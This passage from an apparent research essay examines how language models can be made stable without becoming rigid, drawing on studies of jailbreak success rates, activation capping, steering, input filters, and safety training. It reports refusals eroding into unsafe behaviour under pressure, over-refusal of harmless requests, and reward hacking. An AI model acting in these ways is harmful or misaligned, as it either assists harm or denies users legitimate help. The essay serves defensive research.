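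Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. If each step adds a random error with variance 1 and nothing pulls the run back, the variance after 100 steps is 100. If only 90% of each deviation carries over to the next step, the variance levels off at about 5.3. Growing incoherence could therefore come from a weak pull toward the right answer. It could also come from chance events early on that send runs into different states that are hard to leave, as may happen in Laban and Hayashi's conversations. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study whether errors within one run resemble each other, which would distinguish these explanations.

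High bias doesn't prove that a model is in a deep attractor, because the model may just be following its input. For example, a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in every run but drop it after one sentence of correction. Bias is measured without perturbing the model, so it can't show how strongly the model resists change.

The split between bias and variance also depends on what varies between runs. In the harmful-request example, suppose each wording always gives the same result. Most of the error across the ten wordings is then variance, but a researcher who tested only one of the three successful wordings would find pure bias.

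### Rigid and unstable at once

A single learned rule can make a model look both too rigid and too unstable, even though the model isn't stuck in either case. Suppose a model adds up suspicious cues in a request and refuses when the total is at least 2. The question about killing a Python process scores 3, so the model refuses it every time. A harmful request reworded without the usual cues scores 1, so the model answers it. Lowering the threshold to 1 would stop the harmful answer but cause more harmless requests to be refused, and raising it would do the reverse.

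Existing defenses show this trade-off. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares how often they reject harmful and harmless prompts, and describes how reducing jailbreaks increases over-refusal. A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model has better judgment or just refuses more readily. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts and, separately, on 15 prompts that they should refuse, running each of the 15 five times per model. It concludes that ranking the models by refusal rate puts them in the wrong order.

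A model's refusal rate is also a poor measure of how firmly it refuses. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested tool-using agents and counted how many of their initial refusals of unsafe requests gave way under continued pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of the adversarial runs, and 8% of those refusals gave way. GPT-4o initially refused in 57%, and more than a quarter of those refusals gave way. For Mistral Large 3, 60% of initial refusals gave way.

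In *BLINDSPOT*, 47% of Claude Haiku 4.5's initial refusals gave way to unsafe behavior. In Jordan's experiment, the same model complied with only 0.3% of the requests for an opinion after a harmless question. The requests were very different, so the two figures don't measure the same barrier, but they show that a model can look rigid on one kind of request and easy to sway on another.

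## Can a model be made stable without making it rigid?

Researchers have made models harder to push off course with little loss on standard tests, but those tests rarely measure whether the models still change when they should. Doubling the depth of the double well makes random escapes much rarer, but it also raises the critical steady input from 0.385 to 0.77, so a correction of strength 0.5 no longer moves the particle to the other well. A useful stabilizer has to help a model resist irrelevant pressure while still letting it respond to legitimate correction.

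### A floor under the assistant persona

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which limits how far a model's activations can move away from the default persona along the Assistant Axis. At certain layers, it changes the activations h of every token as follows:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection (the position of h along the axis), and τ is the floor. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −3, so the step adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. The part of h perpendicular to the axis stays the same in both cases.

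In the landscape picture, this is a wall on one side. The activations can still move freely in the other direction, and the wall doesn't pull them toward a center.

Lu and colleagues chose the floor from the projections of 912,000 sampled answers. They compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. They had to cap several neighboring layers at once to get a useful effect. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

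Capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Without it, these jailbreaks worked 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35%. A jailbreak can also act through directions that capping doesn't affect.

Lu and colleagues checked for lost abilities with four tests: instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), school math (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). The best settings left performance about the same, and some improved it slightly. But the researchers used these same tests to choose among many combinations of layers and floors, so luck may partly explain why performance didn't appear to drop. Testing the chosen settings on new problems would give a fairer estimate.

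### What the four tests miss

The floor is high enough to affect legitimate requests. Lu and colleagues report that it lies at about the average position of the default assistant's answers, so about half of those answers fall below it if they are spread evenly around the average. The average role-playing answer must also fall below it, because the axis points from the average role to the default assistant. Capping would therefore move a model playing a typical fictional villain toward the assistant, just as it moves one encouraging a delusion.

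None of the four tests measures role-play or creative writing, though both are common uses. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how young people on the chatbot platform Character.AI invent characters and write scenes with them. Some of these users said this had improved their writing.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives a reason to expect capping to make fiction somewhat worse. It breaks activations into simpler components (features) and suppresses them one at a time. For 11 of 92 narrative features, suppression made the assistant comment on the story or give the characters its own manner of speaking. Capping is a different intervention, but it could have a similar effect if it weakens the same features.

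In a more encouraging example from Lu and colleagues, Qwen with capping still agreed to play the insider-trading broker from their jailbreak, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Researchers could test whether capping makes the writing worse by asking readers to compare stories written from the same prompts with and without capping, without telling them which is which.

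Lu and colleagues included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that capping might weaken this ability. But a single score can miss changes in how a model comforts someone. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) divides expressed empathy into three components and finds that models don't represent it as one trait. Personas also changed empathy in ways that the directions for these components mostly didn't capture. In Lu and colleagues' case studies, capped models still offered emotional support and encouraged users to talk to other people, though the researchers don't claim that these replies were the best possible.

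### Pushing all the time, or only when needed

Constant steering adds the same vector to the activations at every token. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a study of models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored, defines this method alongside floors and upper limits. The table compares a floor of 5 with a constant addition of 3.

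| Projection before | With the floor | With constant steering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 |

The floor leaves the answer at 6 unchanged but erases the difference between the answers at 2 and 4. Constant steering preserves all the differences but moves answers that needed no correction. Which method makes a model more rigid therefore depends on where legitimate requests put the projection. If they all leave it above 5, the floor doesn't affect them. If a ghost story puts it at 2 and a comic sketch at 4, the floor raises both to 5, and they no longer differ along the axis.

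When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the assistant, harmful responses fell significantly and refusals rose slightly in some models. In most cases, the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that such steering lowered the rate of harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9% in nine languages. This 55% cut is close to the result for capping, but the experiments differ too much to rank the two methods.

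Steering often changes behaviors other than its target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested many pairs of behaviors in three models. In 33 to 50% of the pairs, steering one behavior significantly changed the other, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. Many of these side effects involved a shift between short answers and long, explanatory ones. A safety test that ignores length and style would miss these shifts.

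Another option is to steer a model toward refusal only when a detector recognizes an attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used this method to lower the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98.2% to 3.3% over 600 attempts. The detector almost never triggered on ordinary task prompts, so general capability didn't suffer. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a harder test, because a detector that mistakes them for attacks would make the model refuse them too.

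### Breaking repetition loops

Farid tested three ways of controlling repetition in GPT-2. They removed most or all exact loops, but none clearly beat the best fixed temperature, 0.8, at which 82% of the texts were coherent.

The **heating** controller raises the temperature when it detects a loop, just enough to give the model a 90% chance of escaping during the next repetition. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts ending in loops from 68% to 6%. But the share that were repetitive without an exact loop rose from 32% to 94%, so every text was repetitive with or without the controller.

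**Rollback** deletes a loop from its first token onward, forbids that token at that position and samples again. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.

**Feedback** adjusts the temperature after every token, based on the last 32 tokens:

change in T = 0.05·(r − 0.02) − 0.01·max(0, s − 3)

Here r is the share of four-token sequences that have already appeared in the text, and s is the average surprise of the tokens, which is high for incoherent text. The temperature always stays between 0.4 and 1.1. If half the sequences are repeats and the text isn't surprising, the temperature rises by 0.024 per token, so reaching 0.8 from 0.4 takes about 17 tokens. This controller reached the coherent range from any starting temperature, but the share of coherent texts varied from 21% to 83%.

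Farid's explanation is that the controllers change the noise, but the loop is stored in the context. This fits the heating experiment well, because the repeated phrases stay in the context after the model escapes the loop and make further repetition more likely. It is less convincing for rollback, which deletes the loop. The low temperature may be enough to explain the repetition there, since fewer than a quarter of the texts were coherent even at a fixed temperature of 0.6.

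A repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once the model has used them, removed the repetition but made 73% of the texts incoherent. Farid suggests editing the stored context or steering the activations instead.

### What a continuous filter cannot do

Munshi and colleagues argue that no continuous filter on a model's input can remove a region of harmful behavior if all the scores in that region exceed the harm threshold by some positive margin. Let f(x) be the harm score of the model's answer to prompt x, with scores above τ = 0.5 counted as harmful. A filter D can rewrite a prompt before the model receives it, but must leave harmless prompts unchanged.

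The argument assumes that f and D are Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how fast they can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y) and d(D(x), D(y)) ≤ K·d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between two prompts, and L and K are constants. If L is 2, for example, two prompts that are 0.1 apart can differ in harm score by at most 0.2.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves the weaker result that a continuous filter that leaves harmless prompts unchanged can't bring every score below the threshold, as long as harmless and harmful prompts belong to one connected space. In such a space, a series of harmless prompts can come ever closer to a prompt that scores exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. The filter leaves each prompt in the series unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt they approach unchanged, with its score still at 0.5.

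But a filter can leave a borderline prompt unchanged and still make every harmful prompt harmless. Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1 that is also its harm score, and prompts above 0.5 are harmful. A filter could leave every prompt up to 0.5 unchanged and replace any higher x with 1 − x, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. This filter is continuous, with K = 1, and spares all harmless prompts. After filtering, no prompt scores above 0.5, even though some originally scored far above it. A positive margin is therefore not enough to guarantee that a region of prompts stays harmful after filtering.

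Bhatt and colleagues give a condition that does guarantee that a prompt stays harmful:

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)·d(x, z)

Here z is the unchanged borderline prompt, and ℓ is the most the filter's changes can alter the score per unit of distance. If ℓ and K are both 1 and x is 0.1 away from z, the filter can lower x's score by at most 0.2, so a prompt that scores 0.8 will still score at least 0.6. So harm has to rise steeply near the boundary, and the filter's changes must affect the score much less. In the example with 1 − x, no prompt meets this condition.

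Munshi and colleagues tested three filters on Llama-3-8B and found no violations of a related lower bound:

f(D(x)) ≥ 0.5 − LK·(distance from x to the harmless region)

However, they estimated L at 6.75 and K at 13 or more. With these values, the bound falls below zero at a distance of about 0.006, while each cell of their map is 0.04 wide. Harm scores can't be negative, so almost no result could have violated the bound.

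The filters barely changed the share of explored cells that were harmful, which was 93.9% without a filter and between 89.0% and 94.2% with one. But with a filter that rewrote prompts according to a set of principles, the search reached far fewer cells, and the number of harmful ones fell from 370 to about 107. Only 27% of the originally harmful cells were still harmful with this filter, compared with 70% for a paraphrasing filter and 76.5% for one based on how unusual the text was. The search may have failed to reach some of the missing cells.

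The proof doesn't apply to filters that refuse outright, because they aren't continuous. Such a filter can pass a prompt that scores 0.49 and block one that scores 0.51. Munshi and colleagues conclude that shrinking the harmful region substantially would require a filter that is discontinuous and reduces usefulness. But a perfect blocking filter would let every harmless prompt through. Real filters reduce usefulness because they misjudge some requests, and the theorem doesn't cover how often that happens.

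Retraining is also outside the theorem, because it changes f itself, and so are filters that check the model's answer.

### Training deeper safety

Training could teach a model to return to safe behavior after it starts to deviate. Mao and colleagues tried this on reasoning models, whose reasoning often identified a risk but then justified answering anyway. They collected 15,000 harmful requests and had the models correct their own flawed reasoning in one of two ways.

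In Safety Recomposition, the model keeps the part of its reasoning where it recognizes the risk, rewrites the rest, and trains on the corrected version. In Safety Backtrack, the model keeps the flawed reasoning and adds a self-check that leads to a safe answer. It trains only on the self-check and the answer, so it learns to recover from the flawed reasoning without learning to produce it.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, along with two earlier training methods. Unsafe scores are averages over five tests with harmful requests, and reasoning scores are averages over four science, math and coding tests.

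| Training | Unsafe score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 14.9 | 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 9.6 | 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9 | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1 | 84.9 |

Both new methods made the model much safer while preserving most of its reasoning ability. But these nine tests don't show whether it now refuses too many harmless requests. The training requests were all harmful, so the model could have learned to stop and refuse whenever anything looks risky. That would lower the unsafe score without affecting performance on math problems, which rarely look risky.

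The tests also don't show whether the safe state is deeper. Safety Backtrack comes closer to training the model to recover after a disturbance, yet it scored slightly worse than Safety Recomposition on this model. Researchers could compare recovery by inserting the same unsafe reasoning into models trained with each method and counting how often each still reaches a safe answer. They could also insert equally suspicious reasoning about harmless requests to see whether the models recover from that too.

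### What an agent keeps in memory

A long-running agent can't always keep its full history, so its developers have to decide what stays in the context. In the experiments on instructions given piece by piece, restating the user's requirements recovered only about half of the lost performance when the model's early answers stayed in the context. This suggests keeping the requirements and dropping the early answers. Starting a new context with an accurate list of the requirements might recover most of the rest.

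Getting a model to wait before answering seems less effective. *Found in Conversation* (2026) tested four such methods, including separate judges that let the model answer only when it had enough information. None consistently improved performance, and performance fell with many combinations of model and method. Early answers may therefore be only part of the problem, or the judges may have let the model answer at the wrong moment.

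Reminders can reinforce a persona or an instruction without deleting anything, and they should help if a persona fades because the growing conversation outweighs the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests a second possible cause: training rewards socially expected replies, which may draw a model away from personas that would reply differently. A reminder would not remove that tendency.

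*ContextEcho* (2026) proposes countering persona drift in long coding sessions by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminds the model it is an AI assistant and gives an example of the required format. On four other formatting tasks, the exchange raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points. A similar exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well, so the improvement probably didn't come from a more stable persona.

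Dropping history has its own risks. If a summary omits a user's correction, the model will repeat the old mistake. If it omits earlier requests, it may hide a harmful plan that someone has spread over many harmless-looking messages. A fair comparison of memory rules would therefore include conversations in which the early messages matter and others in which they are a distraction.

### Measuring both sides

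A fair trial of any of these stabilizers needs two numbers from the same model. P is the share of irrelevant pushes that change its behavior, and C is the share of legitimate corrections that do. One way to combine them comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people and machines tell signals from noise:

d′ = z(C) − z(P)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling pushes it should resist from corrections it should accept.

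Suppose a model changes its answer after 40% of irrelevant pushes (P) and 80% of legitimate corrections (C). Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes the two, is about 1.1. If a stabilizer only makes the model harder to move, d′ stays the same, so lowering P to 10% also lowers C to about 43%. If C instead falls only to 75%, d′ rises to about 2.0, which means the model has become better at distinguishing corrections from irrelevant pushes. The calculation assumes that the model's responses to both kinds of push follow bell curves of equal width, so researchers should report P and C as well as d′.

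The two kinds of push should be as similar as possible in length, tone and position in the conversation. For a math answer, the irrelevant push could be "Are you sure? That looks wrong to me," and the correction could point out a number that the model misread. For refusal, researchers could pair a persuasively framed harmful request with a harmless request that uses similar words. For a persona, one push could be emotional pressure on the model to claim a special bond, and the other could be a user's request for a bitter, sarcastic character in a play.

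They would also have to check whether a legitimate change lasts. The sarcastic and cold styles that Reani and colleagues requested moved back toward the models' defaults over 100 turns, which testing only the first reply would miss. A test of capping could request such a style, measure it again after 10, 50 and 100 turns, and then ask the model to drop it. They should also record how often the floor changes the activations, because a floor that is active throughout a legitimate scene is a warning sign even if the first few replies look normal.

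Each test also needs undisturbed runs for comparison. The researchers should choose the stabilizer's settings on one set of conversations and report P and C on another set that includes attacks designed with knowledge of the stabilizer.
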